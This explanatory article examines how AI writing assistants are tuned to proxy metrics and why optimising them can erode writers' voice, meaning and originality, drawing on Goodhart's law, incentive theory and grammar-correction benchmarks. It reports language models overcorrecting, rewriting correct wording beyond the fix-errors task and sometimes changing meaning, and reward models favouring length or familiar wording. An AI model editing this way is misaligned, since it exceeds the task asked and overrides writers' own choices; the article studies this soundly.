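# When AI writing assistants optimise polish instead of what the writer wants

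## How writing assistants edit, and the scores they are tuned to

AI writing assistants are programs that correct, polish or rewrite text that a person has drafted. Probably the best known is Grammarly, whose maker renamed itself Superhuman in 2025. Superhuman reports in *How We Build* that its language models handle more than 100 billion requests a week. Companies build and judge writing assistants using things that software can count, such as grammar errors, accepted suggestions and ratings. These counts are proxy metrics, which are measurable substitutes for goals that are hard to measure. Most of them describe surface quality, meaning correctness, fluency and polish as far as they can be judged from the wording alone. Writers usually want surface quality, but they also want to sound like themselves and keep their meaning, and an edit can improve the surface while damaging both.

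Here is an invented line from a message to a friend, with three edits of it.

- Draft: "So me and my sister has been fixing up grandad's boat, which, its a wreck, but its our wreck."
- Errors fixed: "So me and my sister have been fixing up Grandad's boat, which, it's a wreck, but it's our wreck."
- Made fluent: "My sister and I have been fixing up Grandad's boat. It's a wreck, but it's our wreck."
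- Rewritten: "My sister and I have been restoring our grandfather's boat, and although it is in poor condition, the project has become deeply meaningful to us."

None of the three edits contains any errors. The first fixes the original's errors with four small changes and leaves the other wording alone. Researchers in grammatical error correction, the field that studies how to fix language errors in text, call this a minimal edit. It keeps "me and my sister", which a strict reader may dislike, and the abrupt shift at "which, it's a wreck". The fluent version smooths both out and would pass in a work email, but it loses the parts that sounded like somebody talking. Researchers call this a fluency edit because it makes a passage read more naturally, whether or not the passage contained an error. The full rewrite would suit a cover letter, but it loses the joke and changes what the sentence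 tells the friend. The reader could infer the affection from "our wreck", whereas "deeply meaningful" states it outright.

### Rules, trained correctors and language models

The simplest assistants work from rules that people write by hand. In LanguageTool, an open-source checker, a rule is a pattern with a message attached. One example in its developer guide looks for "bed" or "bat" directly before "English" or "attitude", underlines the word and suggests "bad". A rule can include exceptions for contexts where it would raise a false alarm. A rule that changed "its" to "it's" before "a" or "our" would fix the apostrophes in the boat sentence. Such a program could not produce the cover-letter version, because nobody has written a rule with that text as its replacement.

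A trained corrector learns from pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. *GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) describes one built at Grammarly. It gives each word one of 5,000 tags rather than writing a new sentence. One tag keeps the word, one deletes it, 1,167 add a particular word or punctuation mark after it, and 3,802 replace it with a particular word. The other 29 make grammatical changes, such as turning a plural into a singular or joining two words with a hyphen. Because a word can take only one tag at a time, the program goes over the sentence repeatedly. The first pass changes "A ten years old boy go school" to "A ten-years old boy goes school", the second changes that to "A ten-year-old boy goes to school", and the third adds a full stop.

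The researchers also made the tagger more cautious. They added a fixed bonus to the probability of the "keep" tag and set a minimum probability of error below which the program leaves a sentence alone. On CoNLL-2014, a standard test built from learners' essays, precision (the share of the program's corrections that are correct) rose from 66.7 to 77.5 percent, while recall (the share of needed corrections that it makes) fell from 49.9 to 40.2 percent. F0.5, the field's usual combined score, rose because it weights precision more heavily than recall.

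Other trained correctors are designed like machine translation systems. They write out a complete corrected sentence, as if translating from bad English into good. They could change anything, but in practice they stay close to the draft. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) attributes this to a bias towards copying the source.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes the draft and an instruction and generates a new text piece by piece. It has no "keep" tag, so a word from the draft survives only if the model generates it again, and repairing a sentence is the same operation as rewriting it. Karpo and Chernodub report that when these models are told only to correct the grammar, they also swap synonyms, polish the style and rephrase clauses that had nothing wrong with them. Changing correct wording when the task is only to fix errors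 is called overcorrection. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) likewise describes the models as good at fluency edits but poor at keeping to minimal ones.

Language models tend to rewrite by default, but prompting can restrain them. Karpo and Chernodub banned paraphrase in the prompt, experimented with lists of permissible error types, and submitted sentences in batches, which made the models edit less. With a prompt refined this way, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 0.38 points of the best specially trained single model on one benchmark. Further training can also restrain a model. Grammarly's red underlines now come from a language model. Databricks' *Running LLaMA at Scale* describes it as a small version of Meta's Llama that Superhuman trained further for error correction. Superhuman's engineers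 measured its precision and recall and ran an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions. In 2022, Grammarly was combining hand-written rules, a tagger and a translation-style rewriter, according to its *Innovating the Basics*.

Assistants also offer rewriting as a separate feature. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* describes a Grammarly tool that rewrites a whole text in a preset voice, such as "the scholar", or in one modelled on samples the user submits. *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite* (Dotson, 2026) reports that an assistant Superhuman announced in November 2026 learns from a user's past responses to draft text that sounds like them. This claim comes from the company rather than from a test of the product.

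### What the scores count

Error counts are the most direct of the proxy metrics. Writer, a company that sells an assistant to businesses, publishes its formula. For a document of *w* words with *s* suggestions in some category, such as clarity, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{w/75}{w/75 + s}$$

and the overall score is the average across categories. A document of 10,000 words with 50 clarity issues gets 73 for clarity. One issue for every 75 words always gives 50, and no issues always gives 100. If a checker found just the four errors in the draft about the boat and put them in one category, that category would score 6. Each of the three edits would score 100, the cover-letter version included.

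Readability formulas ignore errors altogether. The best known, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the length of sentences and the length of words:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means the text is easier to read. Microsoft Word includes this score in its readability statistics, according to an AI-generated answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026). In a 2020 guide to its reports, Grammarly recommends 60 or more as a starting goal and equates 60 with the reading level of an average American 13-year-old. Fanshawe College's *Using Grammarly* recommends that authors aim for 50 to 70.

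A single sentence is far too short for the formula to be reliable, but it can show what changes the score. The draft about the boat scores 90 both before and after its errors are fixed, because no word gets longer. The fluent version scores 99 because it splits the sentence in two, and the rewrite scores 53. If Grammarly's scale follows Flesch's, as the age equivalent suggests, only the rewrite falls inside the college's band. An author aiming for a higher score would reject the rewrite, while one aiming for the band would choose it, and neither choice would depend on how the writer sounds.

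Acceptance rate is the share of an assistant's suggestions that users take. Unlike the formulas, it reflects the writer's judgement, and companies use it to decide what their programs show. Grammarly's *How We Use AI to Enhance Your Writing* (2019) explains that when many users ignore a suggestion, staff adjust the algorithm behind it. By 2022 the company gave more weight to which suggestions users accept, ignore or dismiss, and how they rate them, than to precision and recall. When Grammarly built a button for accepting several suggestions at once, it wanted users to accept 95 percent of the bundled suggestions and not undo them afterwards. Users had been taking grammar and spelling fixes more readily than suggestions about clarity or tone, so the team adjusted how confident the model had to be in each category before the button would include a suggestion, and reached about 98 percent.

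An acceptance records a writer's decision about one suggestion when it appears. The writer may accept it because the change is right, or because it seems harmless and the deadline is close. The log entry is the same either way, so finding out the reason takes usage studies and interviews.

Language models are also shaped by another kind of scoring, called preference training, before a writer opens the product. Typically, human raters compare two responses to the same request. Developers then train a reward model to predict the raters' judgements, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. A rater who compared two versions of the boat sentence would normally know neither the friend nor anything else the writer had written, so they would have to judge mostly on surface quality.

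### Two Grammarly scores

Individual users of Grammarly see a performance score. According to Grammarly's *What is Performance and how is it calculated?*, the program currently measures a document's accuracy from its word count and the number and types of issues detected, then ranks the result against documents by other users with similar goals. A score of 90 means that the document is more accurate, by Grammarly's own detection, than 90 percent of theirs. Because the score is a rank, an unchanged document can lose points when other people's documents improve. If the checker flags sentence fragments, a writer who uses them will rank below one who avoids them, however well the fragments work.

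Grammarly gives companies on its Enterprise plan an Effective Communication Score. Grammarly's *From Words to Value* (2025) reports that the score's designers considered counting accepted suggestions but decided against it, because a fifth-grader who accepted ten corrections to an email would score higher than an English professor who needed none. They chose to count "suggestions remaining" instead, the issues that Grammarly has identified and the user has not addressed.

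The calculation starts with the number of remaining suggestions per 1,000 words in four categories: correctness, clarity, consistency with the company's style guide and consistency with its brand tone. A fifth category, inclusivity, uses a rate per 100,000 words because its issues are rarer. The program converts each result into a percentile against other Enterprise customers and averages the five percentiles. A company at the 90th percentile for correctness, 80th for clarity, 70th for inclusivity, 60th for style and 50th for brand would score 70. According to Grammarly's help page *Introducing the Effective Communication Score*, the style and brand figures drop out if the company has not set up style rules or a tone profile. Without those two figures, the company in this example would score 80 for the same prose.

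That help page also describes the score's inputs differently from the engineers' post. On that page, the score is based on how often staff accept suggestions and on the tones that the program detects in their writing. The two accounts differ on how to score the professor, who has no suggestions to accept. Under both, people who do receive suggestions have an incentive to accept them, since each acceptance leaves one fewer. Grammarly's *How can I improve my organization's Effective Communication Score?* advises managers to encourage staff to review and accept suggestions. It also advises them to add the company's own terms to the dictionary and to set writing preferences, which reduces false alarms without changing anyone's prose.

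The engineers acknowledge that the score depends on how accurately Grammarly identifies problems. The scoring is also circular, because the same program finds the issues, proposes the fixes and counts the issues that remain. Neither account explains whether a suggestion still counts as remaining after the writer has considered and dismissed it, which matters to someone defending a deliberate choice. The score does include the company's voice, under brand consistency, but not the individual writer's.

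### Goals that an error count leaves out

For an individual writer, voice is the set of qualities that make a text sound like its writer, to the writer or to readers. Part of it is idiolect, one person's recurring habits of wording, rhythm and punctuation, like the "So" and the stray "which" in the draft about the boat. Software can count these habits. Voice also includes the writer's stance towards the claim and the reader, which *The Cost of Perfect English* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) examines through hedges such as "perhaps", words of certainty such as "undoubtedly", rhetorical questions, and the pronouns "we" and "you".

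Meaning is what a text asserts, how strongly it asserts it, and what it leaves the reader to infer. Originality is how far a text's ideas and wording differ from what other people would have written. Ownership is the writer's sense that the text is theirs. *Nonslop* (2026), a game-based study of writing with AI, links ownership to small decisions about wording and structure, which writers can give up without noticing when they accept a fluent suggestion. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), an assistant that had no sample of the writer's style often suggested generic professional rhetoric. The suggestions were usable, but they added to the sense that the draft reflected the assistant's voice.

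Even a perfectly accurate error count would not measure voice, meaning, originality or ownership, because it only compares a text with the rules of a language, which are the same for every writer. To judge voice, a program would need other texts by the same person. To judge whether an edit kept the meaning, it would need the draft and sometimes the writer's intention as well. It would need many other essays to tell whether one resembles them, and only the writer can report whether the text feels like their own.

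Researchers often ask people for ratings and report the difference between two groups or two versions as an effect size, written *d* or *g*. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average. If unedited texts average 5.5 for "sounds like me", edited texts average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

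### Three gaps between score and goal

A score can leave out a goal and stay the same whether or not an edit meets it. Writer's formula, for example, gives 100 to both the corrected boat sentence and the cover-letter version. A company can also leave a goal unmeasured after writing it down. Grammarly's *One Model to Rule Them All* (2025) sets three requirements for a small correction model: good suggestions, preservation of the user's voice, and speed. For speed, it gives a target of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and a result of about 210. For voice, it asserts that the model preserves it and adds that the model is highly precise, correcting only when it is confident of an error. High precision protects a writer from needless changes, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining changes sound like the writer. The same post traces some of the model's faults to training data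 that included slang and non-American dialects. A habit that looks like noise in that data may be part of how somebody writes.

Sometimes a score goes up because of the same change that damages the goal. If a clarity checker flags "which, it's a wreck" as wordy, cutting it improves the score but removes the most recognisable part of the sentence. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Liu and Zhu had four models polish 106 essays by Chinese university students to the standard of elite academic English. Errors went down and, by their account, the core arguments survived, but words such as "we" and "you" fell from about 17 per 1,000 words to between 2 and 5. That drop would count as an improvement under a rubric that rewarded impersonal academic prose. The study does not show that training on any particular score caused the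 drop, and the instruction itself asked for heavy polishing.

The writer's own goals can also conflict. A job applicant may want to sound like herself and also like the people who usually get the job. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a study of political opinion writing with participants in the UK, found such a conflict when testing changes meant to make an assistant less distorting. The changes reduced the extremity that people disliked in the AI's writing, but they also reduced the confidence that people liked, and enthusiasm for the assistant dropped.

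Each gap needs a different repair. Where a score misses a goal, a designer can add a measure of it. Where a score rewards harm, the designer has to change the target, because adding another measure will not help much while the old one still determines which suggestions appear. Where goals conflict, the assistant needs to ask the writer who will read the text and what she is willing to give up, since even a perfect measure of voice would not show how much of it this applicant wants to keep. A designer cannot work out which repair to make from the acceptance rate, because it counts an applicant who overlooked the loss of her voice the same as one who knowingly traded it away.

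## Why raising a measured score can lower an unmeasured quality

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers start relying on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Pushing a score higher sometimes stops helping and sometimes does harm.

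### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. In the simplest model, the metric *M* is the goal *G* plus random noise. Suppose an assistant generates twenty versions of a paragraph and keeps the one with the best clarity score. That version is probably clearer than most, but the checker probably also overrated it. If real clarity and the checker's errors both follow bell curves of the same width, a version that scores 10 points above average will, on average, be only 5 points clearer than a typical one.

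Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because every inexact metric has it. On its own, it causes disappointment rather than damage, since the chosen version is still better than a random one. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, objects that Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong, not about this kind of error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the effect as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to counter, because anyone who knows how noisy a metric is can discount the high scores.

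Discounting works less well if the metric is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the frequency of very large errors determines whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. For example, a clarity checker might usually be close to the truth but give a superb score to one sort of gibberish. An assistant that searches twenty versions for the highest score will rarely come across that gibberish, but one that searches a million may well select it.

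Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation produces texts unlike those the metric was tested on. The Flesch formula works for ordinary prose because shorter words and sentences usually make it easier to read. But the highest possible score, about 121, goes to texts like "Boat. Wreck. Fix.", where every sentence is a single word of one syllable. A page of that would be exhausting to read. The formula fails here because it is too simple. In other cases, the relationship between the score and quality changes past some point, and this may be true of error counts. When a draft is full of mistakes, clearing a flag usually helps the reader. Once the mistakes are gone, most of the remaining flags are false alarms or deliberate choices, and clearing them removes style.

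Causal Goodhart happens when people change a metric that was only a sign of the goal. A magazine editor may notice that cleanly spelled submissions tend to be better argued, because careful writers check both. If every contributor then uses a spelling corrector, the arguments stay as they were and the editor can no longer judge much from the spelling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem: if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better. A company that does badly on style and brand tone could also change the metric directly, raising its Effective Communication Score by deleting its style rules and tone profile.

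Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. A teacher who graded students on how many errors they fixed between drafts would give them a reason to plant errors in the first draft. Job applicants who know that recruiters screen for polish can run their letters through an assistant, and polish then mostly indicates which applicants used one.

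Any of these can affect a writing assistant, but extremal Goodhart comes closest to the usual complaint that correction helps for a while and then starts to hurt.

### A fixed budget for correctness and voice

A toy calculation shows how that can happen. Let *g* be a text's correctness and *v* its voice, and suppose that any gain in one is an equal loss in the other, so that *g* + *v* = 10. Let the text's value to its writer be the square root of *gv*. The value is high when the text has a good amount of both, and zero when either is missing.

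| Correctness *g* | Voice *v* | Value to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only *g* sees steady improvement down the table. The writer gains until (5, 5) and loses after that. The losses also get steeper. Raising correctness from 5 to 8 lowers value by 1 unit, and the last two points lower it by 4.

The turning point depends on how much the writer cares about each quality. If value is $g^{a}v^{1-a}$, it peaks where *g* equals 10*a*. The table uses *a* = 0.5, which might suit a message to a friend. For a job application, *a* might be 0.8, which makes (8, 2) the best text. If an assistant moves both texts from (5, 5) to (8, 2), the value of the message falls from 5 to 4, while the value of the application rises from 5 to about 6.1.

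### Paying for one task out of two

Economists studied a more general version of this problem long before AI writing assistants existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when only part of the job can be measured. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill what the tests covered.

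Their cleanest result is about a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom make these assumptions:

- The contractor's cost depends only on the total attention he gives the job, so attention to one part makes attention to the other more costly.
- He will do some work willingly without a bonus.
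- The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasured part gets no attention.
- His pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus (or penalty) proportional to measured performance.

Under these assumptions, the best bonus is zero. With any positive bonus, the contractor earns more by moving attention to the measured part, so he moves all of it and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for measured performance makes him abandon the measured part instead. With a fixed wage, he does not mind how he divides the time he is willing to work, so he can follow the homeowner's wishes. The result holds even if he does not mind financial risk.

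The result applies most directly to the people who build or use an assistant, because software earns no wage and does not get tired. A product team whose bonus depends on acceptance rate has less reason to spend a month on voice. An employee whose manager watches the Effective Communication Score may spend an afternoon clearing suggestions instead of deciding what to say.

The bonus need not be zero if the tasks compete less fiercely. When measurement is exact and both tasks get some effort, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best bonus for the measured task reduces to

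$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is how much harder extra effort on one task becomes as effort on the other grows, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as effort on it grows. The bonus should shrink, possibly below zero, if the tasks compete ($C_{12}$ is positive), and grow if work on one makes the other easier ($C_{12}$ is negative). A strong incentive to fix errors is therefore harmless to the writer's voice, or even good for it, where fixing errors makes that voice easier to convey.

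Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider ways to avoid the problem without changing the bonus. An employer can put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, or restrict what a worker may do where rewards would distort the work. An assistant that may fix only definite errors and must leave all other wording to the writer resembles both arrangements.

### Leaving something out of the goal

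Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, leave out the worker and the wage and study a machine that optimises its objective. A user values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent her from having unlimited amounts of all of them. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that ranks posts. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a value of 16, and its objective covers only revenue and engagement. As it optimises, it can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the value is 20, but it ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the value is about 14, lower than at the start.

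Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles at some final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could score higher by reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources on one in its objective, so the state would not be final.

A minimum may be tolerable, so they also ask when the outcome must be bad. They show that, under two conditions, optimising for long enough will push the user's overall value below any given level, whatever optimisation method the machine uses. Roughly, the first condition is that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.

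The second condition matters for writing. An email that has lost the writer's voice is often still usable, so the harm from losing voice may be limited. Changes in meaning can do much more harm. A fluent edit that reverses a warning about a medicine could be worse than no text at all. The theorem also concerns unlimited optimisation, whereas an assistant that edits a draft once may stop well before the user is worse off.

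The researchers propose two solutions. In the first, the machine holds constant every attribute the objective omits, so any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. A writing assistant can approximate this by making minimal edits, because leaving the wording alone protects the writer's voice without anyone having to measure it. In the second, the user keeps revising the objective so that it always covers the attributes whose improvement matters most to her at that point. Small steps will then make her better off, provided that the machine never reduces an omitted attribute without a gain in return.

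Overcorrection violates that last condition. Under Writer's formula, the cover-letter version of the boat sentence scores no higher than the version with four small fixes, but it loses more of the writer's voice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that without the condition, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

### When correctness costs no voice

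Both theoretical results and the toy calculation depend on competition between the measured and unmeasured qualities, but often the two don't compete. Changing "my sister has" to "my sister have" in a sentence that begins "So me and" removes nothing the writer would miss. In the toy calculation, her draft was below its budget. If it started at (2, 6), with a value of about 3.5, fixing the plain mistakes could take it to (4, 6), with a value of about 4.9 and the voice intact.

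Correcting errors can even help readers notice the writer's voice, since someone who stumbles over "its a wreck" may miss the joke that follows. Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend a larger bonus in this case.

The two qualities start to compete when the same words affect both, as often happens with dialect, deliberate fragments and unusual punctuation. The budget is therefore a reasonable assumption for the later stages of polishing, but not for the first few corrections. It also overstates the conflict when an assistant makes a bad rewrite and a better one would have kept both qualities.

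### Why preference training may favour familiar wording

Human ratings could penalise originality, rather than just fail to measure it, if raters prefer wording they have seen before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do, and call this preference typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

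To measure familiarity, they use a base model, meaning a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had training as an assistant. The more probable the base model finds a response, the more typical it is. For a request *x* and a response *y*, they write the reward that raters' judgements imply as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

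where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the base model and $\epsilon$ is noise. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typicality.

Preference training typically raises the reward while penalising the model for drifting away from the base model. With β as the strength of that penalty, the best possible trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

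$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model would choose a stock phrase 60 percent of the time and an equally good but fresher one 40 percent of the time. With no bias, γ is 1 and the split stays the same. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the stock phrase's share rises to 69 percent. If α is four times β, it rises to 88 percent. The bias works as a tiebreaker, so it matters most where many answers are about equally good, as in a story or a personal letter.

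*Verbalized Sampling* draws evidence from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness scores, and checked whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness score. Using two base models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65. A response that was one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness score. In four other preference datasets, five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred response in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs.

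The HelpSteer result is the stronger of the two, because the other comparison did not hold quality constant and some of its preferences came from AI models. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more typical one might also be clearer or more relevant, and the regression has no term for length. The estimates of α also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. They therefore support the direction of the bias, but they can't be used directly in the formula to calculate how much training will narrow a model's writing. The raters were also judging a chatbot's answers, not edits to somebody's draft.

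If raters' taste were the main cause of narrowing, most of the narrowing should occur during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much a model's answers to the same request differed in meaning at successive stages of training. They followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, across 15 tasks. In one version, learning to imitate example answers removed 62 percent of the base model's variety and preference training removed another 4 percent. In the other, the losses were 38 and 23 percent. The stage at which variety was lost depended on the training data, which is evidence against typicality bias as the whole explanation. The bias may still contribute, because the example answers came from other AI models that may have already acquired it.

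Karouzos and colleagues also found a clear case of a score rising while an unmeasured quality, variety, fell. Another AI model preferred the fully trained versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons. But sixteen stories the trained versions wrote to the same prompt contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) later tested whether a model that learns to write predictably also learns to prefer predictable writing. The study followed two small model families through training, both as writers and as judges of short stories. The stories became 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25 percent in the other, almost entirely during imitation training. When judging which story was better, no model shifted towards the more predictable one by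 as much as one percentage point on the central estimate, although the data could not exclude a shift of about five points for the most different pairs. This weakens the idea that AI judges pass the bias on, but the study did not test whether human raters have it.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the human writing they should match, so narrowing is not inevitable. As a remedy for narrowing, Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several responses along with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this no better overall than simply asking for many answers, though that result does not affect the explanation for narrowing.

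Familiarity may also matter in editing. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three AI models rewrote personal narratives, and the rewrites had 4.5 to 22.6 percent lower perplexity than the originals. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Typicality bias would produce a drop like this, but so would imitation training or removing ordinary mistakes.

### Where the turning point lies

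More predictable writing is not always worse. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared professional short stories with continuations by 28 language models. The professionals' sentences were typically two to four times as unpredictable to the models as the models' own, and the gap was wider for models with assistant training. Quality scores rose with unpredictability, but with diminishing returns at the extremes, which Sui reads as a sign that quality may peak at a high but not maximal level of unpredictability. This fits the idea of a turning point, but it is a correlation in fiction and does not show how heavier or lighter editing by an assistant would affect a draft.

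Theory cannot show whether real assistants have passed the turning point. That depends on how much of the writer's voice each further correction removes, how many plain mistakes the draft contained and how much the writer cares about sounding like herself. Researchers have to measure these, preferably at several strengths of editing. In the toy calculation, a study that compared only the draft at (2, 8) with the heavy rewrite at (8, 2) would find a value of 4 for both. It would conclude that editing made no difference and miss the lighter edit that was better than either.

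## What grammar-correction benchmarks reward

Researchers in grammatical error correction have counted needless edits for years, because the field's main score penalises them heavily. Their benchmarks pair faulty sentences, mostly from language learners' essays, with human annotators' corrections, called references. A program corrects the same sentences, and a scoring tool measures how closely its changes match the references.

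### Scoring edits against a reference

The usual scoring tool is ERRANT. It aligns the draft with the program's version and lists every difference as an edit, such as "has" to "have". It then does the same for the reference. An edit counts as correct if the reference makes the same change in the same place. ERRANT works out precision, *P*, and recall, *R*, from these matches, and F0.5 combines them:

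$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The draft about the boat had four errors: "has", the small "g" in "grandad's" and two missing apostrophes. If the reference fixes only those, five possible correctors would score as follows.

| What the program does | *P* | *R* | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes three errors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Fixes two errors | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Fixes all four and makes one stylistic change | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
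| Fixes one error | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Fixes all four and makes six stylistic changes | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

If a text has four errors, a program that corrects them all but adds one stylistic change scores the same as one that corrects only two and changes nothing else. A program that corrects a single error scores higher than one that corrects all four and adds six changes of its own. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, explain that benchmarks for language learners give precision more weight than recall because a wrong suggestion is worse than a missed error.

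F0.5 doesn't measure voice, but it partly protects it. If the reference keeps the abrupt "which, it's a wreck", a program loses points for smoothing it out. The score therefore rewards a strategy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, which is to hold constant whatever the objective omits. This protection depends on the annotator, because a program loses points for keeping "me and my sister" if she treats it as an error.

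### Minimal edits or fluent ones

Researchers disagree about what a reference correction should look like. Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*, give the case for minimal edits in teaching. Drawing on annotation guidelines from 2003, they argue that a correction should help learners say what they meant. Telling learners to express it differently may discourage them, and it shows them how to avoid an error rather than how to fix it.

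Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), in *JFLEG*, argue that minimal edits often leave a sentence sounding unnatural. One learner wrote, "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". Minimal edits change "such well" to "so well" and "drag" to "dragged". A fluency edit rephrases the sentence to say "such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it". To reward fluency edits, the researchers built a benchmark, also called JFLEG, from 1,511 learner sentences, each with four corrections by crowd workers. On average, a correction changed 13 characters, compared with 6 in two older collections of minimal edits.

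The JFLEG benchmark scores programs with GLEU, which measures how many short runs of words in a program's version also appear in the human corrections. GLEU also deducts points for runs that the humans changed and the program left alone. A program can therefore lose points for keeping an awkward but grammatical phrase that the humans changed.

The choice of benchmark affected which program looked best. AMU, a system tuned to F0.5, led on CoNLL-2014, a minimal-edit benchmark, but had the lowest GLEU score of the four systems tested on JFLEG. CAMB16, a neural system, came third on CoNLL-2014 and first on JFLEG. Two of the researchers ranked the outputs themselves and also put CAMB16 ahead of the other programs. But it had changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences they examined closely. For example, it changed a learner's sentence about advertising making them buy something unplanned to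 "First, please let me buy something bad."

In practice, the two approaches overlap. The JFLEG researchers told crowd workers to be conservative, and only a quarter of the corrections in the researchers' sample contained a fluency edit. Fluency edits also involve more guesswork. For example, "compelled" is a guess at what the learner meant by "drag", and a writer who pictured shoppers going along against their will might want to keep the odder word.

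### Language models and overcorrection

When ChatGPT appeared, it did well on JFLEG and badly on minimal-edit benchmarks. *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested it with instructions to keep the original sentence structure as far as possible. On BEA-2019, a minimal-edit benchmark of essays by learners and native-speaking students, its recall was 70.5 percent, higher than any specialised system's in the comparison. Its precision was only 32.1 percent, so about two in three of its edits did not match the reference. Its F0.5 score was 36.1 out of 100, compared with 75.9 for the best specialised system. Adding examples to the prompt raised ChatGPT's score by only a couple of points.

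On JFLEG, ChatGPT's best GLEU score was 63.5, close to the record of 64.7 and above the 62.4 that human corrections averaged when scored against one another. GLEU measures overlap with the human corrections, so a program can outscore people without correcting better than they do if its wording overlaps with several people's more than theirs overlaps with each other's.

Fang and colleagues also asked three postgraduate students to judge corrections of 150 sentences by ChatGPT, two specialised programs and Grammarly. The students found ChatGPT the most fluent and the least likely to leave errors, but also the most likely to make changes beyond those in the reference corrections. Grammarly made such changes more often than the two specialised programs, even though the researchers used only its free correctness suggestions.

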